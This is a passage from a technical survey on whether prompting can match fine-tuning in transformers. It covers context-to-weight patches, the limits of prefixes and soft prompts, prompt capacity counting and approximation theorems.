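A real block also has a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the output of the feed-forward layer. Part of δ therefore bypasses W, so Dherin and colleagues also add δ to the feed-forward layer's last bias vector. They patch a stack of blocks from the bottom up. Once the first block's output matches the run with the context, the second block gets the same input as in that run, and so on up the stack. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched and prompted runs agreed to within about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti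 and Achour, 2025) independently extended the single-block result to later blocks and to every position in the sequence, with a separate rank-one update for each position.

Many current language models have no bias vectors, and their feed-forward layers are more complicated. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, by Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, covers these designs, starting with Google's Gemma. Gemma's feed-forward layer has two input matrices instead of one. It passes the result of one through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the result of the other, entry by entry, so that one acts as a gate. It also normalizes its vectors on the way in and on the way out. If z and z_C are the normalized inputs without and with the context, each input matrix gets the patch

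ΔW = W (z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖²

This is the earlier formula with normalized vectors. The part of the context's effect that passes through the skip connection goes into the final normalization's scale vector, which has one trainable multiplier per entry.

The general theorem has two conditions. A change to the weights must be able to make up for any change in the layer's input ("input controllability"), and it must be able to add any desired vector to the layer's output ("output controllability"). Goldwaser and colleagues show that common designs satisfy both, provided that certain activations aren't zero. These designs include Llama, Falcon, Qwen and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. If the final normalization has no trainable scale, an exact patch may not exist, because the layer's output then has a maximum length but the vector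 it would have to absorb does not. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

They tested the patches on Gemma 3 with one billion weights. One of their five text prompts asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step of the answer, they computed new patches that absorbed the prompt and the tokens generated so far. They then ran the patched model on the latest token with no context and compared its prediction with the ordinary prompted model's.

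With 32-bit numbers, every predicted token matched and the probabilities were almost identical. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% of the tokens matched. The patch to the scale vector divides by numbers that can be close to zero, which magnifies rounding errors. A more stable version, which moves most of that change into the layer's last weight matrix, raised the match to 100%. Falcon-7B matched on every token in both formats, and the method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

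These results confirm the algebra and show that rounding errors are manageable. They couldn't have shown much more, because the procedure runs the model with the full context, records the activations in every layer, and then solves for weights that reproduce them. In theory, patching the last layer alone would be enough, so the equivalence requires very little of the rest of the network, though in practice this caused numerical problems.

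### Why a patch is not evidence of learning

The theorem holds for any prompt, even one with no examples or task, and for any weights, even the random ones a model has before training. A randomly initialized model can't learn a task from its prompt, but the formula still turns its contexts into rank-one patches. So the existence of a patch doesn't show that the model learned anything from the context, let alone what it would have learned from fine-tuning.

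Dherin and colleagues do connect their patches to gradient descent. They add the context's tokens one at a time and recompute the patch after each, which gives a sequence of weight matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. If token i + 1 changes the matrix by Gᵢ, the change is a gradient step of size h on the loss

Lᵢ(W) = −trace(Gᵢᵀ W) / h

The gradient of this loss is −Gᵢ/h, so a step of size h adds exactly Gᵢ. But anyone can write any sequence of matrices this way, even a random one, by defining the loss after seeing the change. The loss is linear in W, so it has no minimum unless Gᵢ is zero, and it changes with every new token. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the gradient-descent form as an algebraic consequence of adding up updates. They say the substance lies in Gᵢ, which measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

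They have better evidence from regression. With hand-picked weights and linear attention, much as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the patches add up to one gradient step on the squared error. They also took a transformer trained on regression problems and compared giving it examples as context with fine-tuning its feed-forward weights on the same examples. The test error fell in a similar way under both methods, and the two kinds of weight update pointed in similar directions. The resemblance is real, but the model had been trained only on this kind of problem. They didn't repeat the comparison on a language model, where Deutch and colleagues had found little similarity between prompting and fine-tuning.

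### A new patch for every token

If a second query in the example has a = (0, 1), the patch from the first query doesn't change it, because a patch has no effect on vectors at right angles to the one it was made for. But the context may well move this query too. For example, if queries put nearly all their attention on context positions with the value (1, 1), the context pulls every query to (1, 1). The second query then needs its own patch, [ 0  1 ; 0  0 ].

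Adding both patches to W gives a matrix of four ones, which handles both queries correctly. A third query with a = (1, 1) should stay at (1, 1), but this matrix sends it to (2, 2). No matrix can get all three right, because a matrix sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their results. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to (1, 1), then (1, 1) has to go to (2, 2). Changing a bias vector as well would fix this example, since the target is the same for every query, but a bias shifts every query by the same amount, while most contexts shift different queries differently.

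In a bigger model, a single matrix can produce an exact match for more queries at once, up to the number of linearly independent vectors a, which is at most 4,096 in each layer of LLaMA-7B. Beyond that number, an exact match requires coincidence or some special regularity in how the context shifts the queries.

Linear attention has such a regularity because the whole context contributes (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q, a fixed matrix times the query vector q, where vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of context token i. With softmax attention the matrix is no longer fixed, because the softmax divides by a sum that depends on the query. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) similarly expresses the stored keys and values of a context in an ordinary transformer exactly as a change to the weights, but with step sizes that depend on the query.

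The patches also change within a single answer, because each generated token joins the context of the next one. A 500-token answer needs 500 sets of patches. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present their result as a description of what a context does to each token and don't recommend it as a way to run a model. Dherin and colleagues also conclude that a single fixed update probably can't represent a context exactly in a general transformer.

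### Merging the patches into one

An approximate match might still be good enough. Dherin and colleagues proposed to compute the patches for a set of sample queries and then find the one matrix that comes closest to doing the work of all of them. They call it a "thought patch". For queries 1 to n, it is the matrix M that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

and, if the vectors aᵢ point in enough different directions, the solution is

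M = (Σᵢ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ) (Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For the three queries above, this method makes every entry of W + M equal to 2/3. The first two queries then map to (0.67, 0.67) and the third to (1.33, 1.33), so all three miss (1, 1) by the same distance. Dherin and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer regression transformer, using between 1 and 100 sample queries. With few samples, the patch fitted those queries but failed on new ones. The gap in performance between sample and new queries narrowed as they added more samples.

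Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, took thought patches to a language model, Gemma 3 with one billion weights. They fitted one layer at a time, comparing runs with and without the instruction, and usually needed only five or ten sample inputs. They then removed the instruction and tested the patched model:

| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
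|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in an invented 8-entry dictionary | 100% | 99% |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, so high scores are easier to get than on the other measures. A patch also replaced an instruction to rewrite toxic sentences politely. It reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as much as the prompt did, although its rewrites kept somewhat less of the original meaning.

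The dictionary is the most informative test because the model can't have known its entries beforehand, so the patch has to supply them. It did when the questions used the same phrasings as in fitting. When Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the same entries in other words, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% with four. They don't report how the prompted model handled the new phrasings, so some of the drop may come from harder questions, but they attribute it to overfitting.

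Dherin and colleagues' formula did much worse in an outside test by Skianis and Likas (2026), reported in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, on six simple tasks such as giving antonyms or doubling a number. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model was right 89.3% of the time. A fixed rank-one patch based on the formula scored 12.8%, and zero on three of the six tasks. Skianis and Likas caution that the method may be stronger than their version of it, which they tuned only by layer and scale. A rank-one update that they trained by gradient descent on the same 16 examples reached 88.2%, so the patch's low rank doesn't explain its poor score.

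The main experiment used frontier models as editors that could inspect and overwrite the small model's weights but not train it. In most runs, the editor measured the average shift that the examples caused inside the small model and wrote that shift into the weights, which is close to making a thought patch by hand. The finished edits matched the prompt's accuracy, but only with the wording they were made for. With a question-and-answer wording, accuracy fell to 13% after edits by Claude Fable 5.1, while the model with the examples in its prompt still got 89%.

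In another condition, Skianis and Likas told the editor which four wordings would count. Its edits then averaged 78% on those four but only 20.9% on five others. Putting the examples in context gave 79.9% on those five. Ordinary fine-tuned models scored between 17% and 30% on them, so they share the weakness of thought patches. It seems to affect fixed weight changes in general when they come from a few examples in one format.

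Merged patches have done better as a supplement to a context than as a replacement for it. *PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discards most of a long context's stored keys and values to save memory, and fits one patch per context to make up for the loss. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, perplexity (which is lower when the model predicts the text better) was 8.79 with the full context, 18.16 with a fifth of the stored keys and values, and 12.24 with that fifth plus the patch. The patch reversed a little over 60% of the increase in perplexity when it was fitted on text in which the model repeats the context. When it was fitted on the model's own answers to general instructions, perplexity was 17.01, hardly better than with no patch.

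### No way back from weights to context

Even a perfect thought patch would leave a gap in the argument for equivalence, because it too starts from a context and ends with a weight change. Dherin and colleagues' theorem has this form:

For every context c and every query x, there is a weight change ΔW with the same effect.

The conclusion that prompting reaches what fine-tuning reaches needs something else:

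For every weight change ΔW that fine-tuning produces, there is a context c with the same effect on every query x.

The second statement doesn't follow from the first, because the theorem shows that a context can be rewritten as a weight change, not the reverse. The second statement also requires one context to work for all queries, whereas the theorem allows a different weight change for each.

It helps to write out what such a context would have to do. Suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix D to W in one feed-forward layer and changes nothing else. To have the same effect on the numbers entering that layer, the context must change the attention output by a vector δ(x) such that

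W δ(x) = D a(x) for every query x

In the example, W is the identity. If fine-tuning doubles it, then D is also the identity, and the context has to make δ(x) = a(x). It must move (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 2), and double every other query in the same way. The theorem doesn't establish whether any context can do this, because it starts with the δ from a run that already included the context. The changes a context can produce depend on the model's keys and values, and attention can only average the values.

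For many weight changes, no δ would work. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the vectors entering a feed-forward layer have 896 entries, and each input matrix maps them to vectors with 4,864 entries. W δ therefore always lies in a subspace of at most 896 dimensions, but D a(x) can fall outside it. When it does, no context of any length can have the same effect at that point in the network. The prompted model might still produce a similar final output in another way, such as through later layers, so this doesn't prove that prompting can't reproduce the fine-tuned behavior.

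## What a prefix can change in a fixed model, and how much it can hold

A prefix is anything that comes before the input, whether text, soft-prompt vectors or trained keys and values. To reproduce a weight change, a prefix has to shift the attention outputs correctly for every input, and the softmax restricts which shifts are possible. The prefix draws attention away from the input, but within one attention layer it can't change how the input's tokens split the remaining attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi derived this limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024) and concluded that prompting can bring out skills a pretrained model already has but may not be able to teach it new ones.

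### Within one layer

Suppose a query attends to two input tokens whose exponentiated scores are 3 and 1. The softmax divides each by their sum, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix token with an exponentiated score of 4 raises the sum to 8 and takes half of the attention, so the input tokens get 0.375 and 0.125, which is still 3 to 1. A longer prefix adds more terms to the sum, but the softmax still divides both input scores by the same sum, so the ratio stays the same at any prefix length. Fine-tuning can reverse the ratio by changing the query and key matrices so that the exponentiated scores become 1 and 3.

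Let a again be the attention output without the prefix, and α the share of attention that the prefix gets. The output with the prefix is

(1 − α) a + α u

where u is the average of the prefix's values under the query's attention. The shift δ is therefore α(u − a). Suppose fine-tuning would double a, as in the earlier example. With α at one half, the prefix would need u = 3a for every query. It would have to supply a vector that points the same way as whatever the query reads from the input and is three times as long.

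A one-token prefix can't do that, because its u is the same vector for every query. This restriction, which Petrov and colleagues emphasize, matters less for long prompts, because different queries can attend to different parts of the prefix. A head in BERT-Base, an older Google model, uses value vectors of 64 numbers, so 64 well-chosen prefix vectors can span every direction. Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues found that the attention on each prefix position stayed nearly constant across inputs, and in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a 500-vector soft prompt drew attention mainly to about 20 of its vectors.

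A prefix of any length gives the same u to two inputs with the same query vector. In the first layer, a query vector depends only on the token and its position. Two equally long bank messages that both end in a question mark therefore get the same u at that position, whatever they ask about, and only α can differ. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, used this to construct a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit on a given single-layer transformer. The examples share their last token but need shifts in two unrelated directions, and the prefix can supply only one. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, extended the result to layers with several heads and to approximate matches.

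The same limits apply to text and soft prompts, which affect the input only through their keys and values. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this for soft prompts, provided the tokens' positions match. But tokens in text placed after the input can attend to it, so their keys and values vary with the input beyond the first layer. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes such prompts more powerful.

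### New tasks and old skills

Petrov and colleagues tested whether the limit matters in practice by training small transformers and then trying to adapt them. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning with a single vector scored 0%. The pretrained model attends to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't reverse that order.

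Another small model learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one trained vector was enough to raise accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The attention layer seems to prepare all four answers in parallel, and the vector added by the prefix then selects one.

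A deeper model with the same four skills could also combine them. With a 12-vector prefix, it learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, a task it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned this counting task with 92% accuracy using as many trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix, which scored 0%.

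We would expect the sorting result from the derivation, since that model has only one layer. The counting result is harder to interpret, because the one-layer limit doesn't establish what several layers can do, and a failed training run doesn't show that no suitable prefix exists. Twelve vectors are also very few compared with a long prompt. Petrov and colleagues mostly tested toy problems and say it is still unknown how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

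### What changes in deeper layers

By the second layer, the prefix has already moved the input's vectors. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between and a one-vector prefix. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output at token i without the prefix, μ the prefix's value vector, αᵢ the share of attention that token i gives the prefix, and H the combined query and key matrices of the second layer. Up to a constant factor, the second layer's score for query i and key j is

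(1−αᵢ)(1−αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + αᵢ(1−αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + αⱼ(1−αᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ

The first term is the pretrained score, scaled down. The second depends on the key token, so it can raise one input token above another. If it adds 2.2 to the score of the weaker token in the example, that token's exponentiated score rises from 1 to 9, and the ratio changes from 3:1 to 1:3. A prefix therefore leaves the ratios fixed only in the layer where it acts directly, and it can change them in the next layer.

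Fine-tuning is still more flexible because it can add a term tᵢᵀΔHtⱼ, which can favor different tokens for different queries. If all positions give the prefix about the same share of attention, the term the prefix adds favors the same tokens for every query. But the shares can differ, and in real models the feed-forward layers between attention layers also transform the vectors nonlinearly. The claim that prompting can't produce new attention patterns is therefore a conjecture for deep models.

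Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They compared attention maps from the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat before and after prefix-tuning, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the rest, and report significant changes. This is a direct test, but it covers only one example from each of two datasets. They also compared internal representations from the middle of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On a scale where 1 means the same as the original model, LoRA scored 0.998, a 16-vector prefix 0.88 and a 64-vector prefix 0.80. They treat these scores as an approximate measure of changed attention, but the evidence is weak because adding αu moves the representations even when every attention ratio stays the same.

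Their own method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, also can't change the ratios of attention among the input's tokens within the layer. It adds a separate term, φ(q)M, where φ is a fixed function of the query vector q and M is a trained matrix. Yet on a date-understanding task with one training example per class, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 71% with this method, against 67% with LoRA and 21% with ordinary prefix-tuning. So the fixed ratios can't be the main reason prefix-tuning did badly on this task.

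Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to α instead. The attention shares of the prefix and the input must add up to 1, so a prefix strong enough to have an effect also weakens the input. If all scores are equal, a million-token prompt leaves a 100-token query with 0.01% of the attention. For the query to keep half, its tokens need scores about 9.2 higher than the prompt's. A trained model can produce such differences, but it has to do so in every head that must attend to the query.

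Yu and colleagues prove that, for any given transformer, a prompt much shorter than a sufficiently long answer hardly changes the answer's average log-probability per token. The prompt's share of the attention shrinks as the answer grows, whereas a change to the weights applies in full at every token. In practice, the text already written can maintain the prompt's effect. A model that has written a page in French will probably continue in French even if the instruction has lost its influence.

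Other results make prefixes look stronger. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to reasoning problems. The model then scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, higher than with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same data. On competition mathematics, no method improved on the original model's score of about 13%.

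Gupta and colleagues explain the advantage by counting directions. For a given input, a LoRA change of rank r to the value matrix can add at most min(t, r) new directions to the values, where t is the number of independent vectors in the input. A prefix of m vectors can add up to m. On a five-token input, LoRA can add at most five, whatever its rank, while a 100-vector prefix can add up to 100 if the model has that many unused. LoRA has the advantage when the prefix is short and the input is long and varied. But these counts are for a fixed input. LoRA's new values change with the input while the prefix's stay the same, so prefix-tuning may not be able to reproduce every LoRA change even when it can add more directions.

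It is also unclear how much of this carries over to text prompts. In most of the pretrained model's attention heads, the value vectors use less than half of the available dimensions. The trained prefixes had roughly 70% to 90% of their magnitude outside the main directions the model normally uses, and a text prompt may be unable to produce such vectors.

### Counting prompts

A prompt can also hold only a limited amount of information. With 100,000 token types, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a million-token prompt carries at most about 16.6 million bits. There are therefore about 2^(16.6 million) such prompts, and including shorter ones hardly changes the number.

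There are 2 to the power of 17 million ways to label 17 million different inputs yes or no. A prompt produces a labeling if the model gives that labeling's answer more than half of the probability on every input, so each prompt can produce at most one. There are far more labelings than prompts, so almost all labelings are out of reach. This is the counting argument of Yu and colleagues again, applied to a whole task instead of one output string. It holds for every model that reads a million tokens from this vocabulary, whatever its size or weights. With the bank's 77 headings, each label carries about 6.3 bits, so labelings outnumber prompts beyond roughly 2.65 million messages.

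Most of these labelings are random, and nobody needs them. A useful task usually follows a rule that may take only a few sentences to state. The argument shows that prompting can't produce every behavior, but it doesn't identify any unreachable behavior that a developer would want.

The counting argument also doesn't separate prompting from fine-tuning as clearly as it seems to. If the fine-tuning recipe is fixed, including the starting weights, step size and random seed, each dataset gives exactly one fine-tuned model. So the datasets that fit in a million tokens can't produce more behaviors than there are million-token prompts. By this count, fine-tuning can reach more behaviors than prompting only when the training data is too large for the context window or the recipe adds information of its own.

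Chlon and Huang make a similar comparison in terms of information. A context loses whatever the data outside the window would have added. Trained weights lose whatever exceeds their storage capacity, which is at most the number of trained weights times the bits per weight. Both methods can also lose information when the model fails to use what is stored. Training the weights works better when the data left out of the window would have added more information than these other losses remove. If the dataset fits in the window, no data is left out.

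One advantage of limited capacity is that a short prompt can't memorize a large sample. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's success rate on a sample carries over to new inputs if the sample has many more examples than the prompt has tokens. When the prompt has more tokens than the sample has examples, they construct cases where it fits almost every example in the sample but fails on nearly all others. Someone who searches for a million-token prompt and checks it on 10,000 examples therefore has no guarantee that it will work as well on new inputs.

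### Bits in the weights

The capacity of weights is harder to determine, because a weight stored in 16 bits doesn't hold 16 bits of useful information. Researchers estimate it by training models on data with known information content. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies and found about 2 bits per weight, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so everything the models got right had to come from memory. The amount stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

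The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the method of Morris and colleagues but uses random labels, and gets 0.78. For LoRA, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.00 bits per trained weight on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound, because the measure ignores sequences that the model only partly learned. On several smaller models, measured memorization was zero for the largest datasets within the training budget, so these estimates reflect training length as well as capacity.

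| What the model memorized | Bits per weight | Weights needed for 16.6 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2 | 8.3 million |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 4.6 million |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 21 million |
| Random sequences, LoRA weights only | 2.00 or more | 8.3 million or fewer |

The numbers in all four rows are small next to the capacity of a modern model. At 2 bits each, seven billion weights hold 14 billion bits, as much as 840 prompts of a million tokens each, although pretraining has already used much of that space. A LoRA adapter's capacity is closer to a prompt's. By Wang, Chen and colleagues' count, LoRA at rank 16 adds 8.4 million trainable weights to LLaMA2-7B. If each holds 2 bits, together they hold 16.8 million bits, almost the same as the ceiling for a million-token prompt.

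But the prompt figure is an upper limit, while the weight figures are measurements. A prompt reaches that limit only if every token is equally likely at every position and the model can use all of them. Readable text holds far less. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), facts about drug binding took about 27 tokens each when written as sentences, so a million tokens hold about 37,000 of them. In principle, 27 tokens can carry 450 bits, but picking one value out of a thousand takes only 10 bits.

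### A limit for soft prompts

The counting argument doesn't cover soft prompts, because a vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues show that with suitable weights, one soft-prompt vector can select any mapping from single input tokens to single output tokens. One hard token can select at most as many mappings as there are tokens in the vocabulary. They prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one soft-prompt vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences in a non-exhaustive search.

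Meyer and colleagues prove that soft prompts nevertheless have a limit if their vectors have a maximum length r and the outputs only need to be right to within an error ε. The proof compares two numbers:

1. A small change to the prompt can change the output by at most L times as much, where L is a constant of the model. Prompts that differ by less than ε/L are therefore interchangeable. A prompt of p vectors with d numbers each has at most (3Lr/ε)^(dp) versions that are worth telling apart.
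2. Suppose the task is to memorize k input-output pairs with outputs of m tokens. There are at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) lists of outputs that differ noticeably from one another.

When the second number is larger, some lists of outputs have no prompt. This happens when

mk > p · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Beyond that point, the share of lists a prompt can produce falls exponentially as k grows. The number of pairs a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

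For example, if r = 1, ε = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the ratio of logarithms is about 3.6, so 1,000 prompt vectors can fix at most about 3,600 output tokens, or 360 answers of ten tokens. Nobody knows L precisely for a large model, and it could be enormous, but it appears only inside a logarithm, so even L = 10^100 raises the ratio only to about 67.

The result limits prompting less than it may seem to. A prompt that lists the pairs also grows in proportion to their number, so by this measure listing is already optimal up to a constant factor. The theorem rules out an encoding that stores ever more pairs per token. Like the counting argument, it concerns arbitrary outputs, not those that follow a rule.

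A second theorem from Meyer and colleagues sets a limit that holds however long the prompt is. Attention computes weighted averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends roughly on how its vectors are distributed, and at any fixed precision there are only finitely many distinguishable distributions. With the same r and L as above and vectors of 768 numbers, as in BERT-Base, the limit exceeds 10 to the power of 2,500 examples. That is far too high to explain the decline that users see at 100,000 tokens, although Meyer and colleagues present the theorem as a formal explanation of why models get worse with long contexts.

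### Interference

One of those causes is competition between similar items in the context. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes tests where a model must retrieve the latest value of an item that has been updated repeatedly. Accuracy fell as the updates accumulated. This resembles proactive interference in people, where older memories interfere with recalling newer ones. At moderate levels of interference, the models' wrong answers came increasingly from much earlier updates. At high levels, accuracy collapsed and the models gave values that were not plausible candidates. The limit depends on the amount of interfering material, so a model can reach it well before its context window is full.

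The softmax gives one reason to expect this. Suppose the latest value has an exponentiated score of 9 and each outdated value has a score of 1. The latest value gets 90% of the attention when there is one outdated value, but only about 8% when there are 100. To keep its 90% share, its score would have to grow in proportion to the number of outdated values, and the pretrained weights may not produce that growth.

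Interference lowers a prompt's usable capacity below what the counting arguments suggest, by an amount that depends on the content. Gupta and colleagues saw in-context learning get worse on grade-school mathematics as they added worked examples, while Bertsch and colleagues mostly saw continued gains on classification tasks. Examples of one classification task reinforce each other because many of them point to the same label for a new input, whereas a prompt that gives successive values for the same item requires the model to ignore all but one. A long prompt is therefore better suited to conveying a consistent task than to recording a long series of corrections.

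## Proofs that a prompt can make a transformer compute anything

The limits in the previous section hold within one attention layer or for prompts of bounded length. If the prompt can be as long as necessary and the weights are suitable, a prompt can make a transformer compute almost anything. How much this helps a developer depends on the order of the quantifiers. Older results on the computing power of transformers have this form:

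For every computable function, there is a transformer that computes it.

The weights can differ from task to task here, so the statement has no bearing on prompting. The theorems about prompting are stronger:

There is a transformer such that, for every function in a given class, some prompt makes it compute that function on every input.

A developer who wants to replace fine-tuning needs this for one particular pretrained model, whose weights nobody chose to make a proof work.

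### A transformer that executes programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved the stronger statement for all computable functions, those that some program can work out in a finite number of steps. They built one transformer of finite size that takes hard prompts written in a vocabulary of 23 tokens. Each prompt contains a program that works on two tapes whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1. An instruction can move one cell along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain value, or halt.

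For example, take a program that flips a single bit. Each input bit occupies two cells, a 1 followed by the bit itself, so that the machine can tell a written 0 from an empty cell. The program starts at the first cell:

1. Move right.
2. If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 5.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

The transformer runs the program by recording each step in a chain of thought, text that a model generates before its answer. For the input 1, it records that it moved right, that the condition for the jump held, that it wrote 0 and that it halted. It then answers 0. It has no other memory of the tapes and uses attention to reconstruct their contents from the record.

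If a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) needs t steps for a task, the transformer can do it with a chain of thought of at most t log t tokens, up to a constant factor. The chain of thought is necessary. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers without one can't determine whether a string of arbitrary length has an odd number of 1s.

A fine-tuned language model is also a computable function, so in principle the prompt could contain all its weights and a program for running it. A token from a vocabulary of 23 carries about 4.5 bits, so seven billion weights of 16 bits each would fill about 25 billion tokens without compression. Generating a single word would take billions of multiplications, each written out in the chain of thought.

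Even this would not quite meet the definition of reach, because the output includes the chain of thought, from which a separate procedure extracts the answer, and the theorem concerns one correct answer per input, not a distribution over answers. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and replaces the softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest-scoring positions. Qiu and colleagues chose weights that make the transformer execute programs, so their theorem doesn't establish that a model trained on web text can do the same.

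### Storing a function in a prefix

Other theorems use soft prompts or trained prefixes and concern functions of real numbers. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, study a single attention head whose input is one unit vector x, a point on a sphere. They fix the head's matrices, then prove that for every continuous function f on the sphere and every error ε > 0, some prefix brings the head's output within ε of f(x) for all x.

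Each prefix vector stores a point on the sphere and the value of f at that point. For vectors of equal length, a larger dot product means a shorter distance, so the softmax gives the most attention to stored points near x. The output is therefore an average of f over nearby points, as in kernel smoothing. The approximation becomes more accurate with more stored points and with attention concentrated more tightly around x.

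The required prefix could be enormous. For functions with a bounded slope on a sphere of dimension m, where m is at least 8, the number of prefix vectors sufficient to reach an error of ε grows as ε to the power of −(10 + 14m + 4m²). For m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies this number by more than 10^113. If one trains the weights instead, the number of trainable weights typically grows as ε to the power of −m, so halving the error multiplies it by 256 for m = 8. Petrov and colleagues note that their bound may not be tight, so a much shorter prefix could be enough.

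They extend the result to sequences of T vectors with a transformer of T + 2 layers. Two layers compress the whole input into a single number, and each of the others uses that number to compute the output at one position. They think training on real data is highly unlikely to produce this arrangement, and they describe the "pretrained" model of the title as "constructed rather than trained". They also estimate how many ordinary tokens it would take to encode each soft-prompt vector, but the transformer would need suitable attention layers to decode them.

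*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that prompting a transformer with one attention layer and one head can approximate any sequence function with a bounded slope. In this proof, the transformer is chosen to suit the desired accuracy. The result is therefore compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, who start with a given single-layer transformer and construct a dataset of two examples that no prompt can make it fit.

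A prompt can also store a neural network instead of a table of values. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a seven-layer transformer for each vector size d. For every ReLU network of width d and any depth, some soft prompt makes this transformer reproduce the network's outputs exactly. A ReLU network alternates matrix multiplications with setting negative numbers to zero.

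The method decomposes each matrix of rank r into a sum of r products, each a column times a row. The prompt lists the columns and rows, and part of each prompt vector marks the layer it belongs to. The transformer applies the first layer's matrix to the input, generates the result as a new vector, and applies the second layer's matrix to that. A network of ten layers, each of rank 100, takes 2,000 prompt vectors and ten generation steps.

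This is close to what the argument for equivalence needs, because it turns weights into a context. A matrix of rank two, like the smallest useful LoRA changes, would take only four vectors. But the transformer can use them only because Nakada and colleagues designed it to multiply by matrices given in its prompt. Its attention layers use ReLU instead of softmax, and it generates vectors rather than words. The vectors can also be very large. The approximation theorem requires d to be at least 892,297 for once-differentiable functions of eight variables.

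If the first layer uses a special nonlinear function, a fixed number of prompt vectors is enough to reach any accuracy (2,592 for functions of one variable). This works only with unlimited precision. At finite precision, the capacity limits on soft prompts apply again.

### Random weights as the model

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, by Hsu and Lai, studies a transformer whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution rather than specially chosen. The transformer has one softmax attention layer with one head. The theorem covers Hölder functions, which can't change too abruptly. For these functions, the difference between f(x) and f(x′) is at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^α, for some α between 0 and 1. With probability one, the random weights allow soft prompts to approximate every such function, with an expected error that goes to zero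 as the prompt gets longer.

The construction makes the attention layer carry out kernel regression. Start with n examples of the target function, (xᵢ, yᵢ). Kernel regression predicts

f̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where the bandwidth h determines how close an example has to be to count. Multiplying out the square gives a term in ‖x‖² that is the same for every example, so it cancels. The exponent for example i is then

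xᵀxᵢ / h² − ‖xᵢ‖² / 2h²

This is a linear function of x plus a constant. The attention score of a fixed prompt vector has the same form, because the model appends a 1 to x before the attention layer. Hsu and Lai therefore give each example a prompt vector pᵢ with exactly this score and with yᵢ as its value.

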